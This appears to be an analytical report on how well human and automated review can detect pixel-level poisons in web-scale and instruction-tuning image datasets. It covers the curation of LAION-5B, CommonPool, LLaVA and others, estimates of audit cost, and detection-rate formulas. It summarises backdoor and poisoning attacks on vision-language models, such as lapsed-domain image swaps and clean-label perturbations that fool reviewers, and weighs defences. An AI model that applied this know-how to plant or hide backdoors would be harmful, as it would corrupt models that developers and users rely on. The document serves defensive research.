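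A CLIP model then calculated the cosine similarity between the picture and text in each of the remaining 50 billion or so pairs. This measures how closely the lists of numbers representing the picture and the text point in the same direction, with 1 for an exact match. The software kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and other pairs that scored at least 0.26, which removed around 90% of the pairs and left 5.85 billion.

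Schuhmann and colleagues write that human control of such a large collection would be "intractable". They did inspect random samples, including one of text that the software could not assign to a language, which was often the names of products and places. Classifiers scored each image for pornography and watermarks. LAION tagged most of the suspect images and left them in the dataset so that users could decide what to exclude, and it asked users to report anything the classifiers had missed.

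CommonPool, with 12.8 billion pairs, came out in 2023 as part of DataComp, a project for comparing ways of choosing training data. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports that CommonPool's makers also started from Common Crawl and downloaded 16.8 billion images. Software discarded pairs that looked pornographic or offensive, marked faces so that the download program could blur them, and removed images that also appear in common tests. CommonPool has had no CLIP filtering, which happens later, when a developer selects a training set from the pool (*Who's in and who's out?*, 2024).

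A CLIP filter and a person would probably make different mistakes with tampered image-caption pairs. Suppose that pixel changes make a CLIP model treat a picture of a dog as a cat. With the caption "dog", the pair would look fine to a person but may score below the filter's threshold. With the caption "cat", a person would reject the pair immediately, but it may score high enough to stay. The filter could therefore remove some clean-label poisons by accident and keep some dirty-label ones. How often this happens depends on whether the changes mislead the filter's particular model, which for LAION-5B was a small CLIP model from OpenAI.

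### Instruction-tuning datasets: who wrote and who checked

LLaVA, an open vision-language model, set the pattern for many instruction-tuning datasets. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper that introduced it, describes about 158,000 examples that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote about COCO photographs. GPT-4 worked from captions and object boxes that people had attached to the photographs years earlier, and did not receive the photographs themselves. People wrote only a few examples for the new dataset, to show GPT-4 what to produce, and neither they nor GPT-4 had to look at a picture to write the data.

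COCO's workers looked closely at COCO's own copies of those photographs. A developer who gets the photographs from someone else's repackaged version is relying on checks of different files.

The small dataset behind MiniGPT-4, another model from 2023, is at the other extreme. Xu and colleagues used it in their Shadowcast experiments. A model described 5,000 pictures, ChatGPT cleaned up the text, and the MiniGPT-4 researchers checked the descriptions by hand and kept about 3,500. People therefore compared every picture in the final set with its description. That check finds mistaken descriptions, but a clean-label poison would pass because its description is accurate.

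People did far more of the work for PixMo, a group of datasets from the Allen Institute for AI. Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) report in *Molmo and PixMo* that annotators described 712,000 pictures aloud, for 60 to 90 seconds each, and that a language model turned the transcripts into captions. The annotators were guided by a list of questions, including what subtle details they noticed and what style the picture had. Of the annotation tasks described so far, this one gives people the best opportunity to mention odd grain, though they would probably call it a quality of the photograph.

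For another part of PixMo, annotators wrote questions about 73,000 pictures, a text-only language model drafted the answers, and the annotators accepted them or asked for changes. Other parts involved no human viewing by design, as software drew large numbers of clock faces, charts and documents and generated the matching questions and answers.

FineVision (2025), from the AI company Hugging Face, combines more than 200 existing sources into 24 million examples with 17.3 million images. The paper reports that software converted the sources to a common format, while people reviewed the conversion rules and spot-checked the results. Models then scored all of the roughly 89 million question-and-answer turns for formatting, relevance, whether the question needs the picture, and whether the picture fits the text. FineVision's overall quality therefore depends on how carefully people worked on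 each of the original datasets, some of which contain mostly model-written text.

Researchers still use model-made data in 2026, as Jian and Yang did for part of their preference dataset.

### The viewing time

The time needed to look at a whole dataset is

images × reviewers per image × seconds per image.

The table below uses 2.5 seconds per look, the pace of the ImageNet workers in Han and colleagues' pilot, and a working year of 2,000 hours.

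| Dataset | Images | Reviewers per image | Viewing time | Working time for one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4's checked descriptions | 3,500 | 1 | 2.4 hours | a morning |
| A dataset about the size of LLaVA's | 150,000 | 1 | 104 hours | under three weeks |
| PixMo's captioned pictures | 712,000 | 1 | 490 hours | three months |
| FineVision | 17.3 million | 1 | 12,000 hours | 6 years |
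| ImageNet | 14.2 million | 10 | 99,000 hours | 49 years |
| LAION-5B | 5.85 billion | 1 | 4.1 million hours | 2,000 years |
| CommonPool | 12.8 billion | 1 | 8.9 million hours | 4,400 years |

The 150,000 figure overstates the number of photographs in LLaVA, because several examples can share one. For ImageNet, the table leaves out the candidate images that workers voted against, which also took time to view.

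At 1.13 seconds per image, the pace of Han and colleagues' main run, looking once at every image in LAION-5B would take 1.8 million hours. At about seven seconds, the time Fazlija and colleagues' participants spent judging whether a photograph was real, it would take 11 million. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million duplicates in LAION-5B, and skipping them would save only about an eighth of the time.

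People could not have kept up with the software that collected LAION-5B. It ran on about 300 small rented machines, each processing 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes, for a total of 3,300 to 5,000 links a second. At 2.5 seconds an image, keeping up would have taken 8,000 to 12,500 people looking without a break.

At the US federal minimum wage, 4.1 million hours of review would cost about 30 million dollars, not counting management or a second opinion. LAION, which relied partly on volunteers running software on their own computers, could not afford that, but some AI companies could. They have little reason to pay for it, though, if reviewers only glance at the subject of each picture. Software already filters out pictures that don't match their text, and people miss faint noise at that speed.

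Instruction-tuning datasets are small enough for people to look at every image. One person could look at 150,000 pictures in less than three weeks, and a team of 24 could look at all of FineVision in about three months. PixMo's annotators spent at least 12,000 hours describing pictures, about 24 times as long as one quick look at each would have taken. If nobody has looked at every image in a dataset of this size, the developer judged the work unnecessary or too expensive for what it would add.

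### Stanford's search for child abuse images

Since full viewing is impractical at web scale, auditors use software to pick out a few candidates. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group at Stanford University, did this to find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, used four tools:

- PhotoDNA, a Microsoft program, computes a fingerprint of an image that changes little when somebody resizes or recompresses it, and compares the fingerprint with those of known abuse images.
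- Cryptographic hashes are fingerprints that match only if two files are identical.
- Nearest-neighbour search finds images whose CLIP lists of numbers are close to those of images already identified.
- Classifiers estimate how likely an image is to show abuse.

Thiel's team searched LAION-5B for child abuse images and found its first candidates with LAION's own classifier for pornographic content, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the team examined more than 32 million entries, or about 0.5% of the dataset. Most US institutions are not legally allowed to view child abuse images, and the team did not view them. IT World Canada reports that the team sent its matches to NCMEC, the US centre that receives reports of such images, and that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection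 confirmed them where possible.

Press accounts give different totals because they count different things. Gizmodo reports 3,226 suspected cases, while The Register reports 1,008 validated images, a number the researchers thought was probably a significant undercount. LAION withdrew the dataset and later deleted more than 2,000 links, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Even if outside experts opened every suspected case, they looked at fewer than one in a million of the dataset's images.

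This search could not have exposed a pixel-level poison. PhotoDNA finds copies of known abuse images, and a poison made from an ordinary photograph would not match any of them. PhotoDNA fingerprints are also designed to stay nearly the same after small changes, so that abusers can't avoid detection by resizing a picture. A cryptographic hash changes when a single pixel changes, but the search would only have shown that the altered file was not a known abuse image, which is also true of almost every unaltered file.

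### Audits by keyword and by caption

*Multimodal datasets: misogyny, pornography, and malignant stereotypes* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) audited LAION-400M, an earlier dataset of about 400 million pairs. The researchers used LAION's search page, which returned the images whose CLIP numbers best fitted a few typed words. Their searches, including harmless ones about women and nationalities, turned up explicit images of rape, pornography and racist stereotypes. This kind of audit shows that a problem exists but can't measure how common it is, because the researchers chose the search terms and the page showed only the best matches.

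Such a search could have turned up some poisoned images. If pixel changes made the search page's CLIP model treat a picture of a dog as a cat, the dog would appear in the results for "cat", where a person would notice it. But image searches regularly return irrelevant pictures, so the researchers would probably have blamed the search program. The pictures on the page were also small, which hides faint noise, and the content was so disturbing that the researchers would hardly have cared about a misplaced dog.

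In a second audit, *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues compared LAION-400M with the larger English part of LAION-5B. They ran hate-speech detection software on the captions and found a rate of hateful content nearly 12% higher in the larger dataset. This method can cover many more examples than a person could, but it ignores the pictures, so it can't find an altered image whose caption is inoffensive.

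### A privacy audit of CommonPool

Hong and colleagues searched for personal information in the smallest official version of CommonPool, a random 0.1% of the dataset (12.8 million examples). They wrote that even this was hard to examine completely. They used software to read text in the images, and Microsoft's Presidio program to flag names, addresses and identity numbers in that text and in the captions.

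The flags were far too numerous to check one by one. Presidio reported names in 1.3 million captions and in the text of 3.3 million images, and many of its detections were false. The researchers therefore narrowed the search further and inspected only what was left. For résumés, they took these steps:

1. Software searched the text inside the images for words such as "resume" and "cover letter", which gave 3,770 examples, of which 3,634 still had a working image.
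2. People looked at those images and removed any that were illegible, were not résumés or clearly described an invented person, which left 805.
3. People searched online for the person described and kept a résumé only if at least three details matched a public profile or news article, which left 168.

The sample was a random thousandth of CommonPool, so scaling up its 168 résumés gives an estimate of about 168,000 in the full dataset. Allowing for chance, Hong and colleagues give a range of 136,000 to 200,000 and report the lower end as a minimum. They had also found about 14,000 more candidates by searching the captions, but these were too many to annotate.

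In this search, people looked at about one in 3,500 of the sampled examples, or one in 3.5 million of the whole dataset. The software picked out only pictures containing certain words, so a poisoned photograph of a dog would never have reached them, though a poisoned résumé might have. Liu and colleagues' participants found alterations easiest to see on plain white backgrounds, like those of documents. But the people checking the résumés were reading them for names and employers, and had no reason to think a speckled background was anything but a poor scan.

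The audit also shows that people can measure how often software fails without looking at every image. Among the examples where a caption or the text in an image linked a full name to religion, race or sexual orientation, 139 pictures showed a human face, but CommonPool's face detector had marked faces in only 119 of them. Hong and colleagues estimate that the detector missed at least 100 million images of real faces in the whole dataset. A few people could check the detector because people easily recognise faces. To check software that looks for faint pixel changes, they would first need a reliable way to recognise the altered images.

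### Looking for wrong labels

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used test sets for wrong labels. Six of them contain images, including ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 pictures. A model that had not trained on a picture's label estimated how likely the picture was to belong to each category. The method flagged the picture if the model's confidence in a category other than the labeled one was higher than usual for that category.

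On ImageNet, this produced 5,440 candidates. Five Mechanical Turk workers judged each one, and saw the existing label and the model's suggestion side by side, with example pictures of both categories. They confirmed 2,916 errors, or 5.8% of the validation set, though some of these are pictures that fit both labels or that the workers couldn't agree on.

This is about 17 times the error rate that Russakovsky and colleagues found in their 1,500 images, although both groups checked pictures collected by the same method. Northcutt and colleagues counted more kinds of problem as errors, but how reviewers were shown the pictures probably mattered too. Reviewers tend to accept a plausible label when it is the only one shown, as the lone reviewers in Manzini and colleagues' study did, but seeing a strong alternative makes them compare the two.

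Unlike the other audits, this method could pick out clean-label poisons. If the pixel changes mislead the auditing model, it will confidently predict the wrong label, and the method will flag the picture. The workers would then clear it, because they would see a dog labelled "dog". Workers sided with the original label for 2,524 of the ImageNet candidates, or 46%. Most of these were surely ordinary model mistakes, but a developer worried about tampering would want to examine them more closely.

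In larger datasets, the method flagged too many images for people to check them all. In QuickDraw, a collection of 50 million sketches, it flagged about 6.8 million as possible label errors. Northcutt and colleagues had workers check 2,500 of these, found that 1,870 were errors, and estimated from this that about 10% of the collection had wrong labels.

### Images that change after the index is published

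LAION-5B and CommonPool are lists of web addresses with captions and measurements, so each developer has to download the pictures. By then, a website may return a different picture from the one it showed when the dataset's makers collected the caption.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how many pictures in LAION-400M had changed since its release. They downloaded the dataset in April and August 2022, five and nine months after it came out, and counted a picture as changed if the similarity between its CLIP embedding and the one LAION had published was below 0.99. By this measure, 175 million pictures had changed by April and 183 million by August, about 45% of the dataset.

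The original 2018 files of a smaller dataset, Conceptual Captions, allowed an exact comparison. Of its 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those files were identical to the originals.

Most such changes are probably harmless. A website that resizes its pictures or saves them in another format changes every file without changing what the pictures show. But a website's domain name can also lapse, and whoever registers it next controls what its old addresses return. Carlini and colleagues examined a few thousand of the websites with changed images, including the 700 with the most, for signs that somebody had exploited a lapsed name. They found sites still with their original owners, sites for sale and sites that had removed material, but nothing that appeared malicious.

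Some images also become unavailable over time. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their CommonPool sample in April 2025, 21.4% of the links failed, although the dataset's makers had fetched every image about two years earlier. The most common cause was a dead link, and websites refused access in about a fifth of the failures.

An audit therefore applies only to the auditor's own copy. If Hong and colleagues had examined every image they downloaded and found no poison, a developer who downloaded the same list a year later would still have some images that the audit had not covered. Checking only the 183 million changed images in LAION-400M would still take about 127,000 hours at 2.5 seconds each. Comparing checksums would show which files had changed, but not which changes were malicious.

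PixMo's annotators spent a minute or more on each picture they described, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes their captions with web addresses instead of the images, so a developer may train on a different file from the one the annotator saw. FineVision includes the image files, so a developer who downloads it at least gets the same pictures its makers had available for their spot checks.

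## What are the chances that human review catches a poison, and what would raise them?

The chance that reviewers catch a poison depends mostly on four numbers: how many images the dataset contains (N), how many of them are poisons (k), how many images people look at (n), and how often a person who looks at a poison flags it (the detection rate, d). Whether a developer can then find the correct flags among the mistaken ones depends on the false-alarm rate, f.

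### The two formulas

Suppose a reviewer opens one image drawn at random. The chance that it is a poison is k/N, and the chance that it is a poison and the reviewer flags it is kd/N. The chance that this doesn't happen is therefore 1 − kd/N. For it not to happen in any of n draws, that number has to be multiplied by itself n times. The chance of flagging at least one poison is what remains:

1 − (1 − kd/N)^n

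The formula lets the reviewer draw the same image twice, which makes almost no difference in the cases below. It also assumes that the reviewer has the same chance of noticing each poison, independently of the others. Poisons from one attacker probably look alike, so a reviewer who misses one is more likely to miss the rest. In that case, the real chance of flagging at least one is lower than the formula gives.

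The second formula gives the share of flags that are right. If people look at the whole dataset, they should flag about kd poisons and (N − k)f clean images, so the share is

kd / (kd + (N − k)f)

The share of flagged images that are poisoned doesn't depend on how many images reviewers view, because viewing more images increases correct and false flags in the same proportion. If reviewers flag poisoned and clean images at the same rate, that share equals the prevalence, k/N. This is roughly what happened in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, where one image in five was poisoned and participants chose correctly about one time in five.

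### Web scale: 1,000 images out of 400 million

Both worked cases below are illustrations, not measurements of real datasets.

If 0.01% of the images in a dataset of 400 million, about the size of LAION-400M, were poisons, there would be 40,000 of them. Nobody has found that many. The 0.01% comes from Carlini and colleagues, who calculated that in 2023 an attacker could have gained control of that share of LAION-400M's images for about $60 by buying lapsed domain names. If reviewers looked at 1,000 random images and flagged half of the poisons they saw, an optimistic rate for faint noise in photographs, kd/N would be 0.00005 and the chance of flagging at least one poison would be about 5%.

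Better reviewers would not help much, because the sample has a 90% chance of containing no poisons. Even a reviewer who never missed one would have less than a 10% chance of finding any.

Increasing the sample to 60,000 images raises the chance of at least one correct flag to 95%. At 2.5 seconds an image, the viewing takes 42 hours, which many developers could manage. But if reviewers also flag 5.5% of clean images, the upper limit Liu and colleagues found for ImageNet photographs, they would make about three correct flags and 3,300 mistaken ones.

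An attacker may also need far fewer than 40,000 images. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on it. The model then misclassified a picture they had chosen in 60% of cases. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter treat a chosen picture as pornographic, and the attack worked more than 90% of the time.

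With 1,000 poisons, the chance of catching one in a sample of 1,000 images falls to about one in 800. To have a 95% chance, one person would have to look at 2.4 million images, which would take about ten months. The attacker in this experiment controlled the pictures but not the captions, so many of the pairs probably didn't match, and a reviewer who read the captions too might have noticed. Checking for mismatches would at most double the chance, to one in 400.

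### Instruction tuning: every image viewed

Xu and colleagues added between 5 and 200 poisons to 3,500 clean examples. People can look at everything in a dataset that small, so the detection rate matters more. With 30 poisons, both of their misidentification attacks worked more than 60% of the time. With 50, the model mistook Donald Trump for Joe Biden in over 95% of test pictures and a check-engine light for a low-fuel warning in over 80%.

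Suppose a dataset of 3,500 images contains 100 poisons and one reviewer opens every image. If the reviewer is not expecting faint noise, the best available estimate of the detection rate is 0.83%, from Duan and colleagues. The chance of at least one correct flag is then about 57%. However, the 0.83% rests on a single flagged picture. Allowing for chance, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 0.02% to 4.6%, and the chance of at least one correct flag anywhere from 2% to 99%.

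If the reviewer is looking for tampering, a more realistic detection rate is 27.4%, which Zhao and colleagues measured at the same perturbation budget Xu and colleagues used, 8/255. The reviewer would flag about 27 of the 100 poisons, and almost certainly at least one. At a false-alarm rate of 5.5%, they would also flag 187 clean images, so about one flag in eight would be correct.

These two rates come from different experiments, so together they may not match any real reviewer's performance. The table therefore also shows pairs of rates from the same test, applied to both illustrations.

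| Rates taken from | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct flags (100 poisons) | Mistaken flags (3,400 clean images) | Share of flags that are right | Same share at web scale, 0.01% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, budget 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 27 | 235 | 10% | 1 in 2,500 |
| Mixed: Zhao and colleagues' detection rate, Liu and colleagues' ImageNet ceiling | 27.4% | 5.5% | 27 | 187 | 13% | 1 in 2,000 |
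| Liu and colleagues, evasion noise, clean samples shown | 49.4% | 12.5% | 49 | 425 | 10% | 1 in 2,500 |
| Liu and colleagues, evasion noise, original alongside | 62.0% | 5.2% | 62 | 177 | 26% | 1 in 840 |
| Zhao and colleagues, budget 16/255 | 42% | 2% | 42 | 68 | 38% | 1 in 480 |

When poisons are rare, the share of flags that are right is roughly the prevalence multiplied by d/f, and d/f is about the same in the first and third rows. If the prevalence is 0.01% and a reviewer catches half the poisons, half of the flags will be right only if the reviewer flags no more than one clean image in 20,000. The lowest false-alarm rate in the table is 400 times that rate.

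### What a developer does with a flag

One reviewer's flag would probably not lead to action. The reviewer can say only that a picture looks grainy or odd, and most such pictures are harmless. A second reviewer will usually see nothing wrong, and a majority rule would then dismiss the flag. Confirming that somebody altered the picture generally requires an unaltered copy for comparison.

The developer could skip confirmation and delete every image that anyone flagged. In the instruction-tuning example, this would remove 187 clean images, a small loss for someone who has 3,400. But 73 of the 100 poisons would remain, more than the 50 that were enough for Xu and colleagues' attack. Reviewers would have to flag more than 70 of the poisons to leave fewer than 30, and even 30 worked most of the time.

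Confirming one poison is much more useful if the developer knows where it came from, because they can then remove everything from the same website or contributor. The chance of at least one correct flag is the right measure for a developer who does this, but if the developer deletes only the flagged images, the right measure is the number of poisons that remain.

### Raising the detection rate

The remedy with the clearest effect is to pay for a separate check in which reviewers look only for tampering. Comparing Duan and colleagues' result with Zhao and colleagues' suggests that this could raise detection from about 1% to 27%, although the two studies differ in many other ways.

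*How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) tested 48 people from three data-labelling companies on labelled pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels wide. They had to say whether each picture was clean and fitted its label. They caught 91.67% of the poisons in which the attacker had changed only the label, and mistakenly flagged 9.13% of the clean pictures. At these rates, a check of 3,500 images, 100 of them mislabelled, would produce about 92 correct flags and 310 mistaken ones. Professional reviewers are thus good at catching mislabelled pictures, but they raise many false alarms when told to expect poisons. The small size of the pictures may partly explain them.

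A separate check costs much more than labelling. Fazlija and colleagues report that one of their studies, in which 50 people each rate 100 pictures, costs about £215 ($293), including payments to people who failed the entry checks. That comes to about six cents a judgment, while Han and colleagues paid a third of a cent per image for ImageNet labels. At six cents, looking once at each image costs about $200 for 3,500 images, about a million dollars for FineVision's 17.3 million, and over $23 million for 400 million.

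For a small dataset, the developer could afford several reviewers and delete any image that at least one of them flags. If three reviewers each catch 27.4% of the poisons and their misses are independent, they catch 62% together. They also flag about 16% of the clean images. Deleting every flagged image would remove about 530 clean images and leave 38 of 100 poisons. Reviewers tend to find the same images easy, so the real gain would be smaller.

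Showing reviewers the original files at full size preserves detail that compression and shrinking can remove. None of the experiments described so far showed people the same altered images in both forms, so nobody knows how much this would help. The rates in the table probably already assume full-size originals, because researchers testing whether an alteration is visible have little reason to hide it with compression. Reviewers would therefore probably need full-size originals just to match those rates. For a few thousand images, this takes some extra loading time and a changed setting in the annotation tool.

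Showing reviewers a trusted copy of each image raises detection and lowers false alarms, as Liu and colleagues' rates in the table show. No other change to the display does both. But a developer who has a trusted copy of every image can train on those copies instead. Human comparison is useful mainly when trusted copies exist for only some of the images, to judge whether the source of the rest is honest.

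Software can also amplify the differences. If it subtracts the trusted copy from the suspect one and multiplies the result by 20, noise of five steps becomes noise of 100, which anyone can see. This works well if the two files should be identical. If a website has resized the picture or saved it again, the amplified difference shows compression errors and shifted edges everywhere, and the reviewer has to guess which of them an attacker made. Without a trusted copy, software can subtract a blurred version of the picture from the original and amplify the fine detail that remains. That detail includes camera noise and film grain as well as any poison, so false alarms would probably rise. Amplification takes almost no work to set up, but none of the tests on people described here tried it.

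### Measuring the reviewers

Planting known altered images among the real ones lets the developer measure d and f for these reviewers, on these images, with this tool, though it doesn't make poisons easier to see. Without planted images, the developer has to borrow rates from experiments on other people. Planted images also expose reviewers who aren't looking. Liu and colleagues' control pairs showed that their Mechanical Turk workers were answering almost at random.

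Fazlija and colleagues put six attention checks into each session of 106 images. Three were badly distorted pictures that an attentive person would call modified, and three contained a written instruction to choose a particular answer. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two or more checks. This removed 25 people who had already passed tests of colour vision and task comprehension.

Obvious distortions test reviewers' attention but not their ability to see faint noise. The survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) is a better model for testing that ability. It uses photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, each in an unaltered version and in versions altered at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Before they start, participants see examples at 8/255 and 1/255, so they know some changes will be hard to find. A developer who planted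 images altered at these strengths would learn the strength below which reviewers are guessing.

About 80 planted images are enough to measure a detection rate near 27% to within ten percentage points. If reviewers flag none of 100 planted images, their detection rate is probably below 3%.

Planting altered images may also make reviewers more vigilant, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. But the developer has to choose which alteration to plant, and reviewers who easily find 16/255 noise may still miss a slight warping of the image. The developer also has to remove the planted images before training.

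### Letting software choose the images

Software can raise the share of poisons among the images people see. If it flags 90% of poisons and 4% of clean images, poisons are more than 20 times as common in the flagged group as in the whole dataset.

Those rates are close to what Fazlija and colleagues got from GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024. They gave it the same instructions as their human participants and had it rate each picture separately. It rated 95.8% of the real photographs as real. It rated between 89% and 95% of the altered pictures as modified for four of the six attacks, but only 61.4% and 29.5% for the other two. People also found those two the most convincing, but unlike GPT-4o, they did not on average rate pictures from the hardest one as real.

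Checking each picture with GPT-4o cost about a sixth of a cent at June 2025 prices, so 3,500 would cost around $6 and 400 million about $660,000. Among 400 million pictures, it would wrongly flag some 17 million clean ones, which would take people about 12,000 hours to view. Newer models may do better and cost less. The larger uncertainty is whether GPT-4o would notice noise at 8/255, because the six attacks tested changed colours or redrew parts of the picture.

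Results for other software are mixed at best:

- Smutny (2025), in *Dirty and Clean-Label attack detection using GAN discriminators*, trained a network to recognise genuine pictures of a single category. It caught all the tested poisons only once the perturbation reached 0.20. If that is on a scale from 0 to 1, it is about 51 steps out of 255, more than six times the usual budget. A developer would also have to train one such network for every category worth protecting.
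- Jian and Yang tried three filters that look for examples whose CLIP numbers are unusual compared with their neighbours'. Two of the three found only a small fraction of the poisoned preference images, and Jian and Yang conclude that such filters give no reliable protection. They designed the attack, so they had no reason to tune the filters well.
- *Vis-Poison* (2026) tested TruFor, a forensic program that looks for signs of image editing, on 180 altered pictures. It blocked seven of them (3.89%). These were pictures that a model looks up while answering a question, not training data, and the changes altered the evidence in part of the picture.
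- *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) describes poisoned pictures with small logos inserted. Filters that judge one picture at a time miss them, but GPT-4o picked out the repeated logo when it saw several pictures together and was asked about the set. The researchers considered this too expensive to run on a whole dataset. Faint noise has no logo to repeat, so the method may not carry over.

Other filters check whether picture and text agree. *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes its own filter, lists two that use an existing vision-language model for this, and another that fine-tunes a model on the suspect data and looks for patterns in its attention. Like LAION's CLIP filter, an existing model will flag a clean-label poison only if the poison causes it to misinterpret the picture. The attention method requires a training run before anyone knows whether the data is safe, which is feasible for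 3,500 examples but expensive for billions.

A developer can also examine the trained model instead of the data. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) does this for text-only language models. The method compares a model before and after fine-tuning, finds the three tasks on which its predictions changed most, and searches the fine-tuned model's answers to those tasks for recurring words or phrases that never appear in the original model's answers. It raises an alarm if such a word or phrase occurs in at least 60% of answers. The paper tests the method on 216 poisoned models trained with 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples alongside 1,000 clean ones. Detection closely tracked how well the attack had worked, and the method raised few false alarms on clean models.

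This method tests the model's behaviour, so it would not matter how faint the pixel changes were. It would still need adapting to images, and the auditor has to include the affected task among the candidates. For example, an auditor of the model that confuses Trump with Biden would have to think of showing it pictures of Trump.

### Checksums, provenance records and re-encoding

Some protections work without anyone, human or software, judging how an image looks.

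If a dataset's makers record a cryptographic checksum of each file, such as a SHA-256 hash, anyone with the checksums can detect later changes to the files. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of ten datasets, the maintainers of six, including LAION-400M, began to publish checksums of their images. Carlini and colleagues also added an option to img2dataset that discards files whose checksums don't match.

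Checksums detect 100% of swapped images, but they also have a high false-alarm rate, because harmless changes fail the test too. For Conceptual Captions in 2023, discarding every file that failed would have left only a third of the original dataset. Checksums also help only if people use them. Two older face datasets have included them for years, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset verified them.

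A checksum also can't show whether a file was already poisoned when the checksum was computed, so a poison that was on the web page when the dataset's makers collected it gets a valid checksum. LAION-400M's makers did not keep the original files, so its checksums presumably come from a later download and would also match any image swapped in before that download.

Perceptual hashes, which work like PhotoDNA's fingerprints, avoid most of the false alarms. COYO-700M, another web-scale dataset, includes them. But they will often miss a pixel-level poison, and Carlini and colleagues point out that attackers can design images to match a given hash.

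Provenance records show where a file came from, who supplied it and whether the source has changed owners. Carlini and colleagues used these records to look for attacks on Conceptual Captions. Among websites with more than ten images in the dataset, they searched for those whose images had changed and whose domain name had a new owner. Comparing images by content found one website, which belonged to a domain trader and returned an advertisement for every image request. Comparing exact files found two more, but their registrations had only lapsed and the owners were the same. The search left three websites to check, where inspecting the images directly might have required millions of inspections. It would have missed an attacker who had owned a website from the start, or who contributed poisoned examples to a dataset under an ordinary user account.

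Re-encoding every training image, by compressing it again or by resizing and cropping it at random, is meant to destroy a poison's effect without anyone having to find or flag the poisoned images. The only drawback is some lost image detail. The evidence against relying on it is fairly strong, though it comes from people who design attacks. When Xu and colleagues compressed all their training images as JPEGs, the attack they were testing still worked in three of four tasks, and random resizing and cropping did not stop it in any of the four. Jian and Yang tested JPEG compression on poisoned preference data and report that it did not protect reliably.
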